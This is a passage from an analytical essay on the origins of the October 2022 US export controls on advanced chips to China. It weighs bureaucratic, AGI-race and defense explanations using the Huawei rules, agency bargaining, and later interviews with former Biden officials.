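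BIS ended the temporary license at the same time, after asking for public comment. All 13 companies and trade associations that replied wanted to keep it, while most of the 12 individual or anonymous commenters wanted it ended. BIS made one part of the license permanent so that companies could continue security research for existing Huawei networks and equipment. Rasser and Wolf note that the Trump administration also kept granting Huawei licenses for some older consumer technology.

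In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, Chris McGuire recalled that the Trump administration had been trying to stop Huawei from spreading its 5G base stations around the world. The purpose stated in the 2019 notice was different and concerned Iran. Neither purpose had to do with training AI models.

### From one company to two countries

McGuire described the next step as taking the logic of the Huawei rule and expanding it "into a different direction". The Trump administration had cut one company off from almost all advanced chips, whereas McGuire and the other Biden officials wanted to cut a whole country off from certain chips. BIS therefore had to define the chips it wanted to stop, which the Huawei rule had hardly required it to do.

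On February 24, 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied one foreign direct product rule to all of Russia and a stricter one to Russian military buyers. *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) exempted 32 countries that had committed to similar controls of their own: the members of the European Union, plus Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and New Zealand. BIS expected the country-wide rule alone to bring in 2,000 more license applications a year.

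Officials seem to have planned to apply the Huawei rule to China before they thought of applying it to Russia, although the Russia rules were published first. Two people told The Wire China that at a Christmas party in 2021, with Russian troops massing on the Ukrainian border, Jake Sullivan asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was already planning to do to China. Ana Swanson and Edward Wong of The New York Times, in an October 2022 report that the NZ Herald republished, wrote that the effort against China then gained momentum as officials tested economic weapons on Moscow.

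| Date | Target | Foreign-made goods covered | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei | Only goods that older rules already covered | Missed most chips made abroad |
| May 2020 | Huawei | Goods made to Huawei's designs with specified US technology or equipment | Missed chips that other companies had designed |
| August 2020 | Huawei | Any goods made with that technology for Huawei or its products | Other Chinese buyers could still get the same chips |
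| February 2022 | Russia | A wide range of goods, except basic ones | Exempted 32 countries with similar controls |
| October 2022 | China | Chips above set thresholds, and goods for supercomputers or for 28 listed organizations | Left foreign toolmakers and rented computing power alone |

### What the bureaucratic account claims

The bureaucratic account draws on an older argument about how to explain what governments do. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison set out three models. In the usual model, a government acts like a single person choosing the best means to a goal. The AGI, containment and defense accounts all use this model. In the organizational model, a government is a set of large organizations with fixed routines, and leaders mostly choose among things the organizations already know how to do. For example,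 Soviet crews laid out their missile sites in Cuba much as they did at home, which helped American analysts recognize them. In the model of governmental politics, officials with different jobs and interests bargain, and the result may be nobody's first choice.

Hugo Meijer's *Trading with the Enemy* (2016) takes a similar approach to export controls on China. It describes a long contest in Washington between "Control Hawks", who want to withhold technology, and a "Run Faster" coalition, whose members think the United States stays ahead more by innovating and selling than by holding China back. Both coalitions appeal to national security. The "Run Faster" side included security officials such as Michael Hayden, who argued for looser limits on computer exports while running the National Security Agency.

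The bureaucratic account of the chip controls makes three claims: that available tools shape officials' goals, that each rule creates gaps that require another rule to close, and that rules are compromises between agencies. Any of these could be true without the others.

There is decent evidence that the available tools shaped policy goals. McGuire, who led research at a congressional commission on AI before joining the Biden administration, told The Wire China that the commission's analysts saw a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and that the Huawei case then showed that "we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off". The way the plan grew also fits this claim. Biden's incoming staff already had instructions during the transition to work on controls for chipmaking machines. The ban on AI chips extended that plan, and a ban on chips made in Taiwan would have achieved little without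 the tool that BIS had built in 2020.

The legal powers available to BIS even affected how officials described the danger. To stop Americans from servicing advanced chip factories in China, BIS needed a power to regulate people's activities, and the one it had covered support for weapons of mass destruction. Rasser and Wolf explain that the government used this power by treating help with advanced Chinese chipmaking as, in essence, help with such weapons. Some of the weapons language in the 2022 rule looks like evidence for the defense account, but it may be there because BIS needed it to use this power.

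But the existence of the Huawei rule doesn't explain why officials targeted chips for training AI models and the machines for making them. BIS could have used the same legal device to deny China phone processors or chips for cars.

The Huawei case closely fits the claim about gaps. BIS needed three versions of the rule in fifteen months to do what it had set out to do in the first. It also revised the China controls in 2023 and 2024, partly under pressure from Congress. The Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused BIS of putting companies' interests before security. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that officials had done their best with the information available but had to keep updating the rules as it changed.

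This claim is weak as an account of motive because officials see a gap in a rule only if they already want to stop what is getting through. BIS regarded Huawei's purchases from third parties as a failure because it already wanted to cut Huawei off. The frequent revisions were also partly deliberate. Biden's officials decided in advance to update the controls gradually, roughly once a year, as chips improved, according to a study by Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026). Annual revisions are about what one would expect whether officials were patching mistakes or following a schedule.

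One gap, remote access to chips through the cloud, is harder to attribute to planning. In 2022 a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them from a data center abroad, unless the provider knew that the work was for weapons of mass destruction. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2026 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, could still legally train its next model entirely on American cloud services. A policy written from scratch to deny China computing power would hardly have allowed this, but it is unsurprising if officials started from a tool for controlling goods. McGuire defended the gap on strategic grounds, arguing that the United States can cut off a cloud customer at once, whereas a halt to chip exports takes years to have its effect, but conceded that the loophole had become more serious as AI improved.

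### The fight over how far to go

The Carnegie study, based on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, gives the fullest account of the agencies' bargaining. By the summer of 2021, the technology staff of the National Security Council (NSC) had settled on an approach in an internal strategy paper, and the Principals Committee, the council's cabinet-level group, had approved it. An initial plan for the controls was ready late that year. The agencies agreed that the country needed some controls but argued about how strict to make them and whether they would work.

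The NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department favored stricter controls. The Commerce Department, the US Trade Representative and the Treasury favored looser ones, with the Treasury the most outspoken. These positions mostly match the departments' jobs, as Allison's model of governmental politics predicts. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, for instance, and the Trade Representative negotiates trade agreements. The State Department fits less well, because its diplomats would have to deal with Beijing's anger.

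Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, wanted to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. Treasury officials distrusted Beijing, citing its thefts of intellectual property and its broken promises, but they thought a dependent China was safer than a self-sufficient one. They expected China to catch up whatever Washington did. If Chinese AI ran on American chips in the meantime, the United States would have leverage in any later negotiation over AI. Cutting China off would instead push Beijing to build its own chip industry, and the United States might then face a China that was about as capable and no longer needed American suppliers.

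The NSC replied that China would not stay dependent anyway, because Xi Jinping was already trying to replace foreign chips and software. American sales, it argued, would therefore only help the Chinese military and China's hackers build AI models sooner. Research at CSET and at McGuire's commission also suggested that China would find it very hard to copy the machines that make advanced chips. Much of the dispute depended on how quickly China could build its own chip industry if it had to, which nobody could settle in 2021.

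Biden sided with the NSC. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he thought it common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. Resistance from other agencies and industry still slowed the decision and made the rollout more cautious. Biden also wanted caution, and told staff to keep the controls narrow, with phrases like "use a scalpel".

Companies may also have affected the result, though the evidence on the toolmakers conflicts. The Carnegie study describes them as generally more supportive of the restrictions than chipmakers such as Nvidia, supposedly because they had less business in China to lose. But The Wire China reports that the three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, hired a well-known lobbyist and sent a flood of letters to Congress and federal agencies. A person familiar with the companies'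 talks with the administration thought they had cleverly cooperated just enough to convince officials that targeted rules would suffice, and so kept much of their Chinese business. The October 2022 limits on machines for making advanced processors did apply only where no foreign company yet sold an equivalent.

This evidence supports the claim that the rule was a compromise. It counts against the idea that the bureaucracy produced the policy by its own momentum, because the White House pushed for the rule and the department that had to write it was reluctant.

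The delay of about ten months between the plan and the rule is also weaker evidence than it seems, because even a government with a clear aim might have taken just as long. The Carnegie study attributes the delay to high-level deliberation. But if Biden had signed off by early 2022, as The Wire China reports, the question of whether to act was settled for most of that time. BIS still had to draft the text and get other departments to clear it, while the White House tried to bring in allies. BIS was also imposing new controls on Russia that spring, which probably slowed the work.

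The Carnegie paper warns that former officials may flatter themselves. It thanks Sullivan, Tarun Chhabra, McGuire and Adeyemo, among others, but not Gina Raimondo or Alan Estevez, who ran BIS. The story of Commerce's resistance may therefore come largely from the department's opponents. Raimondo did say in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand", which makes the description of her views at least believable.

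### A coalition without an agreed goal

Helen Toner, interim executive director of CSET, went further than anyone in the Carnegie study when she told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in a September 2025 interview that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal of the export controls. She argued that one of the few things people in Washington could agree on was that China was bad, so a policy that would hurt China could win support even if its backers never worked out exactly what they wanted from it or how they would know whether it was succeeding.

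Toner has some authority here, since CSET produced much of the analysis behind the controls and has no obvious interest in calling the result muddled. Toner thinks the original case was for controlling chipmaking machines, a true chokepoint, and that the later focus on chips themselves was a mistake. The White House plan did grow in that order, but McGuire, who also calls the machines the foundation of the policy, sees no mistake in adding chips.

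Toner's remark supports the bureaucratic account more strongly for the policy's backers than for the few officials who drafted it. It is very plausible as a description of Congress, the agencies and the commentators who backed the controls, and it explains how the policy could keep its support while people gave incompatible reasons for it. But the drafters may still have had a definite purpose. A vague coalition would have been useful to them, because nobody had to accept their reasons to vote for the policy.

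### The Taiwan crisis

On August 2, 2022, Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China responded by sending almost 200 aircraft into Taiwan's air defense identification zone in the week after she left, sailing more than a dozen warships nearby, and firing missiles into the sea around the island. Nearly all communication between American and Chinese officials stopped. On August 26 the Biden administration privately told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, and the full rule followed on October 7.

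One former official told the Carnegie researchers that the Chinese reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". A former official also told The Wire China that the reaction had created an "enabling environment" for the controls, but denied that the controls were a direct response to the exercises. The two accounts largely agree, but both come from unnamed officials, who may be the same person.

Neither source explains how the crisis helped, but it may have done so in two ways. The NSC had accepted that the controls would damage relations with China, and people who wanted to delay could point to that damage. Once Beijing had already broken off most contact, there was less left to protect. The exercises also made a war over Taiwan easier to imagine, which would have weakened the argument for continuing to sell China the best chips. The political scientist John Kingdon described the general pattern,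 in which people with a ready-made solution wait for an event that opens a "policy window" and then push their solution through.

If so, the crisis explains why the rule came out in the autumn of 2022 rather than, say, the following spring. It can't explain what was in the rule, because the plan was at least seven months old when Pelosi landed. Officials also had another reason to hurry, since they wanted to act before the H100 reached Chinese buyers. If the administration had mainly wanted a smooth summit with Xi, it would have waited. NSC officials had been considering a meeting between him and Biden since early that year, and the two presidents met in Bali on November 14, five weeks after the rule came out.

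### What momentum leaves unexplained

The decision to act without allies is hard to explain with the bureaucratic account, because agencies that are merely trading concessions do not usually end up taking such a risk. The Biden administration generally preferred to announce such measures together with other governments, as it had just done against Russia, but it had spent months trying to get the Dutch and Japanese to join in on China, without success. Rasser and Wolf estimated that Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands could produce substitutes for the newly restricted American machines within months. Chinese factories might then have had similar machines in 2023, and American companies would have lost the sales for nothing.

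Estevez explained the decision that month as "a down payment" that would show allies the United States had "skin in the game". Other officials told The New York Times that some allies wanted similar measures but feared Chinese retaliation, and that American rules binding foreign companies would impose the restrictions for them. By the end of January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments had agreed to impose controls too, although these remained looser than Washington wanted.

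A defender of the bureaucratic account can cite another remark by Estevez, "We had the rule ready and we decided to execute it," which does suggest momentum. It also helped that the legal device from the Huawei rule let Washington control chips from Taiwan without any foreign government's consent. But BIS held back from using the device on Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines in 2022, and when it extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines from anywhere in the world in December 2024, it exempted both countries. Officials were therefore choosing which risks to take with allies rather than using every tool to its limit, and in October 2022 they gave speed a high priority.

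The plan's origin fits the bureaucratic account even less well. If bureaucratic momentum had produced the controls, they should have developed inside the agencies, in small steps and with no clear author. Instead, several of the people who designed them had worked out much of the case for them at CSET and at McGuire's commission, before they had any official power. By 2021 they held posts at the NSC and the White House science office. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in", and that the team then stretched existing law as far as it could. The law and the agencies limited what this group could do and when, but its members already had their goal when they took office.

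## The White House team behind the October 2022 rule and the AGI account

The designers of the October 2022 rule wrote about AI before they joined the government, and those writings are a useful check on what they have said since ChatGPT made AI famous. The record leaves little doubt that they expected AI to become very powerful and thought chips would largely determine who led in it, but the evidence that they were racing China to AGI is much weaker.

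### From two research groups to the White House

Jason Matheny, the director of CSET, had earlier worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, including advanced AI. He also served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and was chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Chris McGuire, a State Department civil servant with a background in nuclear arms control, directed the Commission's research. Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan were writing for CSET on AI, chips and China.

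In 2021 all five went to work for President Biden. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Matheny took a joint post at the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office, overseeing technology policy at home and abroad. Chhabra became the NSC's senior director for technology, and Khan joined the same staff. McGuire started in the science office and then spent almost three years at the NSC. Buchanan held several White House jobs, including special advisor on AI. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan also names Teddy Collins as a member of the group and says its members were already convinced that computing power was important when they arrived.

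Five officials on the team remember believing that compute was important to AI, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than five independent accounts would be. They knew one another's work, some had written reports together, and they had drawn the same conclusion from the same technical papers.

Once in office, McGuire and Chhabra worked with the NSC's economics staff to find the points in the chip supply chain that China could not get around, and the laws that would let the US government exploit them. The technology staff consulted the Pentagon and the science office, and used what Carnegie calls informal channels to the leading AI laboratories. They kept much of the work secret so that China would not learn how far they meant to go.

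The result was the internal strategy paper that the cabinet-level Principals Committee had approved by the summer of 2021. Carnegie's account of the paper is based on an interview with one former senior White House official. According to the study, the staff concluded that slowing China's technological progress was urgent enough to justify damaging relations with Beijing, but the study doesn't quote the paper or mention whether AGI appeared in it. The committee's approval didn't mean that the whole cabinet accepted the staff's reasoning, since the Treasury and Commerce departments later argued for looser controls.

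### The AGI account, step by step

The AGI account begins with the scaling laws. In January 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, measured how a language model's errors fell as the team used more compute to train it. Over many orders of magnitude the results fitted a simple formula:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

"Error" measures how badly the model predicts the next word in a text. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by about 11 percent. The formula doesn't predict what a model with a particular error can do. But in May 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which was far larger than its predecessors and could translate, answer trivia questions and write passable stories. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the paper and GPT-3 together convinced the people who were about to join the Biden administration.

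If more compute reliably makes better models, then whoever has the most compute should have the best models, although a better algorithm can often make up for having fewer chips. But algorithms spread through papers and through people changing jobs, and China had plenty of data and engineers. It lacked the machines to make advanced chips. Compute was therefore the input to AI that Washington and its allies could most easily withhold.

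On this account, early limits compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American and Chinese developers start with equal compute. The Americans quadruple theirs every year, while export controls hold the Chinese to doubling. After t years the American advantage is (4/2)^t, or 2 to 1 after one year, 8 to 1 after three and 32 to 1 after five. One former White House official told the Carnegie researchers that small policy actions at "the start of the scaling curve" would have large long-run effects. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, McGuire compared the controls to boiling a frog, because China would hardly notice them at first but they would hurt more as the cost of training a leading model rose.

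This reasoning also gives an AI-specific explanation for why Washington gave up the two-generations-behind policy. Developers train large models on many chips at once, so a buyer can make up for older chips by using more of them. If a chip two generations old does a quarter of the work of a new one, four old chips can roughly replace it, provided the buyer can pay for and power them. American officials assumed that the Chinese government would cover such costs. A rule that let China buy unlimited numbers of older chips would therefore not have firmly limited the size of its models. Carnegie gives this as the reason for seeking the largest possible lead. Chhabra's explanation, that China had become a rival preparing for war, is compatible with this one but would apply equally to many technologies unrelated to training AI.

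Finally, the government has to act on a forecast, before the danger is visible. Chips stay in use for years, so if officials wait until a Chinese model is alarming, the chips that trained it will already be in Chinese data centers. BIS published its rule less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people outside the AI laboratories took the scaling laws seriously.

An official could accept all of these steps without believing in AGI, expecting AI never to do more than write software, break into computer networks and plan military logistics very well. The AGI account also requires believing that scaling would eventually produce AI that matches people at almost everything, and that the first country to build it would gain an advantage its rivals could not undo, perhaps because its AI would then design still better AI. The two views are easy to confuse because officials who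 hold either one talk about exponential growth and compounding leads. In the example above, however, the lead compounds because one side buys chips faster, which does not require recursive self-improvement.

There are also good objections to this chain of reasoning. The scaling laws are measured regularities, and in 2021 there was no guarantee that they would continue to hold. Cutting off chips might lead China to build its own industry sooner, which was the Treasury's worry. And if the controls are expected to have their main effect late, weak early results are little evidence of whether they are working. McGuire relies on this point when he says that DeepSeek's strong model of early 2025 did not surprise him. But these objections bear on whether the policy was wise, not on the motive for it, because people can act on a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

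### What the group wrote before taking office

Buchanan argued that policymakers were neglecting computing power in an August 2020 Foreign Affairs essay, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, which the magazine Majalla reprinted. He divided AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and cited OpenAI's estimate that the compute behind the largest projects had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States controlled more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment, so they could slow China's AI development by restricting either chips or the machines that make them.

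Buchanan preferred to restrict chipmaking machines rather than chips. He warned that controls on chips might have diminishing returns, because Chinese chip companies could benefit from losing their Western competitors. Treasury officials would later make a similar argument against Buchanan and his colleagues. He thought China was less likely to be able to build the machines by itself, and that the time to act was probably running out.

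CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, also by Buchanan and from the same year, explains the three ingredients in more detail for non-technical readers. It calls GPT-3 a breakthrough and reports that 88 percent of readers found some of GPT-3's writing convincingly human. But Buchanan also warns that policymakers who don't understand AI will miss what it cannot yet do "despite its hype". This warning is some evidence against the idea that he was trying to start a race to AGI, though a careful believer in AGI might have written it too.

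*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021), which CSET published the month Biden took office, contained the most detailed plan. Khan wanted the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chipmaking machines, materials and the software for running advanced factories. China would then have to keep importing its best chips, and the allies could decide what it was allowed to use them for. Khan recommended that they block sales for military AI, codebreaking, nuclear weapons design and AI-enabled surveillance, but "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses". Khan also wrote that the United States should not act alone where a buyer could go to another supplier.

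The National Security Commission published its 750-page final report in March 2021. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from 2026, summarizes its main proposals: more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. None of these depends on a forecast of AGI. In testimony to the House Budget Committee in September 2020, Matheny had asked Congress for the same kind of equipment controls, jointly with allies.

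| Work | Does it mention AGI? | Lead over China it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan's essay in Foreign Affairs (2020) | No | A "long-term advantage in AI", with no size given |
| Buchanan's "AI Triad" paper for CSET (2020) | Not in its introduction | None in its introduction |
| Khan (January 2021) | Not in its summary or policy aims | Enough to keep China dependent on imported chips |
| The Commission's final report (March 2021) | Its main proposals do not rely on it | At least two generations in advanced chips |

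The absence of AGI from these passages is only weak evidence against the AGI account. In 2020 most people in Washington would have found a policy paper about human-level AI eccentric, so an author who believed in it had good reason to write about nuclear weapons and surveillance instead. If we guess that such an author would have left AGI out 70 percent of the time, and one who gave it no thought would have left it out 95 percent of the time, the omission lowers the odds that the author was a believer by only about a quarter.

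The recommendations are more informative, because they were milder than the rule. The Commission called for a lead of at least two generations, the same number as in the old policy that Sullivan would reject in September 2022. Khan even suggested that Washington could offer to relax export controls in negotiations over China's chip subsidies. Someone who thought the controls would decide a race to AGI would hardly have suggested trading them for concessions on subsidies.

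Khan's paper also differs from the final rule on whether China should depend on imported chips. Khan wanted China to be unable to make advanced chips but able to buy them, which would have given the United States lasting leverage. BIS gave up much of that leverage by banning exports of the best AI chips as well as chipmaking equipment. Treasury officials wanted China to keep relying on American technology, which was closer to Khan's 2021 position than the NSC's eventual policy was. But Khan wanted much stricter limits on equipment than they probably did.

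Something therefore changed between January 2021 and October 2022, and growing concern about AGI is one possible explanation. But the scaling laws paper and GPT-3 had both come out before Khan wrote, so neither can explain the change by itself. Officials may also have acted on intelligence that think tank authors could not read, or concluded that they could not tell civilian buyers from military ones. Khan may simply have recommended in public what seemed achievable. The change is consistent with the AGI account but does little to favor it over the defense account.

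The same paper weakens one argument for the bureaucratic account, which is that the rule left Chinese companies free to rent advanced chips from data centers abroad because its designers were used to controlling goods and overlooked the gap. Khan had listed controls on large purchases of cloud computing among the options in 2021, so at least one designer knew about the gap almost two years before the rule came out. The reason for leaving it open was probably legal difficulty, opposition from other agencies, or a deliberate choice.

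### What the designers and Sullivan say now

Carnegie's report attributes to Biden officials the view that restrictions on technology would be essential for the United States "to win the race to artificial general intelligence". This is the most direct statement of the AGI account in an authoritative study. The study rests on interviews with former officials, but the note attached to this sentence cites no interview. It gives the title of the White House summary of Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping in Bali, while its link leads to a general explanation of AGI by the consulting firm McKinsey. Neither is a likely source for what officials were thinking in 2021.

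The sentence may still be a fair summary of what the researchers heard. Nearby passages about scaling cite interviews, although the claims about exponential growth and the start of the curve all come from the same former official. The study also cites two interviews for the officials' belief that AI, quantum computing and biotechnology were close to revolutions that would bring large gains to the countries that got there first. The officials were thinking in terms of a race, but one that covered three technologies, and AGI is only one possible outcome in one of them.

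Buchanan has spoken most directly about AGI. He told ChinaTalk that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". He said officials had publicly cited nuclear weapons, codebreaking and the chips' other uses short of very powerful AI, and that all of those reasons were true. Yet in the same interview he traced his own conviction to the scaling laws and said his position had always been "maximalist". So the reasons he considers sufficient to justify the policy differ from the ones that first made him want it.

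In McGuire's account too, AGI would have strengthened the case for the policy but was not necessary to it. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that some colleagues were completely convinced the scaling laws would hold, whereas he had probably thought it "a strong possibility, but not at all a guarantee". They agreed that the policy was worth adopting either way. McGuire expected an AI that could think as well as a person to be extremely valuable "even at niche tasks, let alone at every task", and gave examples from war such as logistics, battlefield decisions, autonomous vehicles and cyberattacks.

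A little algebra helps to show what McGuire is claiming. Let p be the probability that scaling makes AI transformative, T the benefit of the controls if it does, N their benefit if it does not, and C their cost. The controls are worth having if

p × T + (1 − p) × N > C

If N is greater than C, and T is greater still, the controls are worthwhile whatever p is. McGuire says the group believed this. If N is less than C, the controls are worthwhile only if p is greater than (C − N)/(T − N). With invented values of 100 for T, 10 for C and 6 for N, an official would need to think transformative AI at least about 4 percent likely. If N is zero, the threshold rises to 10 percent. Someone with no strong view about AI could accept either probability, but both would be too high for someone who regarded transformative AI as science fiction.

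The size of N therefore matters, and McGuire did not say where the benefits would come from if scaling failed. Buchanan points to weapons and codebreaking, but Chhabra has conceded that export controls would hardly affect the small share of chips used for modeling weapons. Without that justification, the case rests mostly on AI that is not transformative but is still useful for surveillance, cyberattacks and military planning. So it is quite plausible that the policy made sense without AGI, but much less plausible that it made sense without any large expectations of AI.

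Chhabra comes close to saying this. He told ChinaTalk in September 2025 that the development of language models had been "a big focus" when the controls took effect, although weapons modeling was easier to explain. Earlier in the interview, Jordan Schneider had called the prospect of much more capable AI "weird sci-fi stuff" and asked how much a small probability of it had influenced policymaking. Chhabra replied by describing what Anthropic's models could do for programmers and hackers in 2025. Neither answer shows whether anyone at the White House in 2022 was planning for AGI.

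Sullivan is the most important witness among the senior officials, because the group worked for him and needed his support. In *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that as national security advisor he had taken very seriously the chance of transformative AI arriving within a few years. He considered it a distinct possibility that he should plan for, but by no means inevitable. Seeing AI models demonstrated early in his time in office had impressed him in a way that descriptions could not.

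But Sullivan also said he had "a hard time" with abstractions such as recursive self-improvement leading to a nation of geniuses in a data center. He prefers to sort AI's risks into concrete types, such as terrorists using it to make biological weapons or a rival country gaining a military advantage, and finds the existential questions too hard to assess for now. Because Sullivan did the most to get the policy approved, his difficulty with the idea is a problem for the strongest form of the AGI account, in which the leader's advantage grows because AI improves itself.

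### Hindsight and present employers

All of this testimony dates from 2025 or later, after AI had become one of the world's largest industries. People who bet early on compute now look farsighted, and they may naturally remember being surer than they were. Sullivan also did not say when he began to take transformative AI seriously. He was national security advisor until January 2025, so it could have been in 2021 or after ChatGPT's release.

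The witnesses' current jobs may also affect their memories. Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, said the company still expected transformative capabilities within about three years. That forecast gives him a reason to stress AI when he recalls the policy's origins, but it is poor evidence of what the NSC expected in 2022. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues publicly for tighter controls, which are easier to defend if they are worthwhile however AI develops than if they depend on a forecast.

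Buchanan could be biased in either direction. Stressing the scaling laws makes the group look prescient, while denying that it needed AGI protects it from the charge that it started a trade war over a speculative idea. Both claims are still credible. The 2020 essay confirms that, more than two years before ChatGPT, he already believed compute was important. The published case for the controls, including that essay, did not use AGI as an argument.

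McGuire's admission that he was one of the less certain members of the group is probably the most reliable of these statements. Someone who wanted credit for foresight would be tempted to claim certainty, especially as the scaling laws had held for years by the time he was interviewed.

### Whether AI companies and donors sold Washington a race

Some critics agree that officials came to believe in a race with China but think other people persuaded them of it. Transformer traces the idea to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report it cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that regulating facial recognition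 could put the United States behind Chinese companies. Defense contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI used the same threat to argue for more military spending on AI, and won large contracts.

The critics also point to philanthropic money. Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has long been concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. It funded CSET and the RAND Corporation, another research institute, as well as a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It had also given OpenAI $30 million and had close links to Anthropic. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder. The magazine therefore had a financial reason to leave out its criticism of the foundation, which makes that criticism more credible.

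Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025) gives a version of this account that focuses more on ideas. Triolo writes that AI safety researchers first developed "compute governance", which means limiting access to hardware to control what people do with AI. They were initially worried about misuse by anyone, but in 2021 and 2022 the concern narrowed to what China might do if it reached AGI first. Former CSET staff then took the idea into the White House and, according to Triolo, heavily influenced Sullivan.

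Parts of this account are well supported. The people who designed the rule came largely from a center that Open Philanthropy funded, and the NSC had informal channels to AI laboratories while it worked on the policy. Matheny's career fits Triolo's story almost exactly. The group may well never have formed without the foundation's money, in which case the donation was one of the causes of the rule.

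However, this kind of cause is different from a motive. If a foundation pays for a research center and its staff become convinced that compute matters, that conviction is still the reason they act. Even if an AI company had persuaded all of them to join a race to AGI, the AGI account would be true, and the critics would have explained where the belief came from. To show that the officials were serving the companies' interests, the critics would need evidence that the officials wanted something other than what they said, and neither Transformer nor Triolo offers much.

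The timing also weakens the critics' case. According to Transformer, leading members of the administration became increasingly worried about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came after the rule. The widely read essays it discusses, in which Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a decisive American lead, appeared in 2024. They may help explain the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but they can't explain a plan that was ready in 2021. Triolo's dates are too late, because Buchanan was already writing about compute as a weapon against China in 2020.

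The technology industry was also divided. Most of the companies that talked about a race before 2022 wanted government contracts or less regulation, and neither requires a ban on selling chips to China. Nvidia had the most at stake, and one NSC official told the Carnegie researchers that its lobbying against the controls was a "scorched-earth campaign". If corporate money had decided the policy, Nvidia would have had a good chance of blocking the controls. The AI laboratories that later supported them were still small. Anthropic, for example, was founded only in 2021.

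Critics make a stronger argument when they question whether the race was real. According to Transformer, China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and is mostly about using AI across the economy. If Beijing was not trying to reach AGI first, there may have been no race, and the policy may have rested on a mistake. But officials who wrongly believed in a race would still have been motivated by it.

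### How far AGI beliefs moved the designers and the approvers

Expectations about AI were almost certainly a major reason the designers wanted the policy. Buchanan wrote these expectations down in 2020, McGuire and Chhabra describe them independently enough to provide further evidence, and the emphasis on chips that train large models is otherwise hard to explain. The evidence is weaker that AGI in the strict sense was a reason. Some members of the group were sure that the scaling laws would hold, and given Matheny's earlier work, it would be surprising if none of them had thought about where that might lead. But no document from before October 2022 shows them arguing for controls on those grounds, and Buchanan and McGuire, the two who have discussed AGI most directly, say that the policy did not depend on it.

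The officials who approved the rule were less focused on AGI than those who designed it. Sullivan had seen the demonstrations and was willing to act on a possibility, which may have been all the designers needed. Buchanan says that Sullivan gave them "a lot of rope" at a time when few people cared about AI and the world was focused on the pandemic, Afghanistan and Ukraine. An official who trusts his experts in this way partly adopts their conclusion without having to share their reasons. The Pentagon supported strict controls because it thought the Chinese military was catching up. The record contains nothing about AGI in Biden's case. Four people told The Wire China that his instruction on economic and technological competition with China in general was to "go for the jugular", which suggests that he was already inclined to approve.

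Some parts of the rule depended less on beliefs about AGI than others. The administration would almost certainly have restricted chipmaking machines without them. Biden's team had instructions to work on this before taking office, and the first Trump administration had already persuaded the Dutch government to block the sale of one advanced machine in 2018. Khan had justified such limits by citing weapons, surveillance and supply chain security, all of which could persuade officials who had never heard of AGI.

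It is less certain that the United States would have banned AI chip sales to all of China if the rule's designers had expected AI to improve only slowly. They would probably have chosen something like Khan's earlier plan, which banned sales for military and surveillance uses but allowed sales to ordinary companies. Continued smuggling might eventually have led them to go further. A broad ban seemed urgent in 2022 because of the belief that AI was about to become much more powerful and that compute would determine who had the best AI. McGuire's testimony shows that a person could believe this and still doubt that AGI was coming, so the rule could probably have been written without anyone who expected AGI.

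The 2021 strategy paper would be the best test of the AGI account. It was written more than a year before ChatGPT, for cabinet members rather than the public, when its writers had much less reason than they do now to shape the story. If it warned that the first country to reach human-level AI would gain permanent dominance, the AGI account would become much stronger, both for the officials who approved the rule and for those who designed it. If it discussed only military AI and the growing importance of compute, then AGI was at most a background concern for a few of its writers.

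## Officials' speeches of 2022 and 2023 and the containment account

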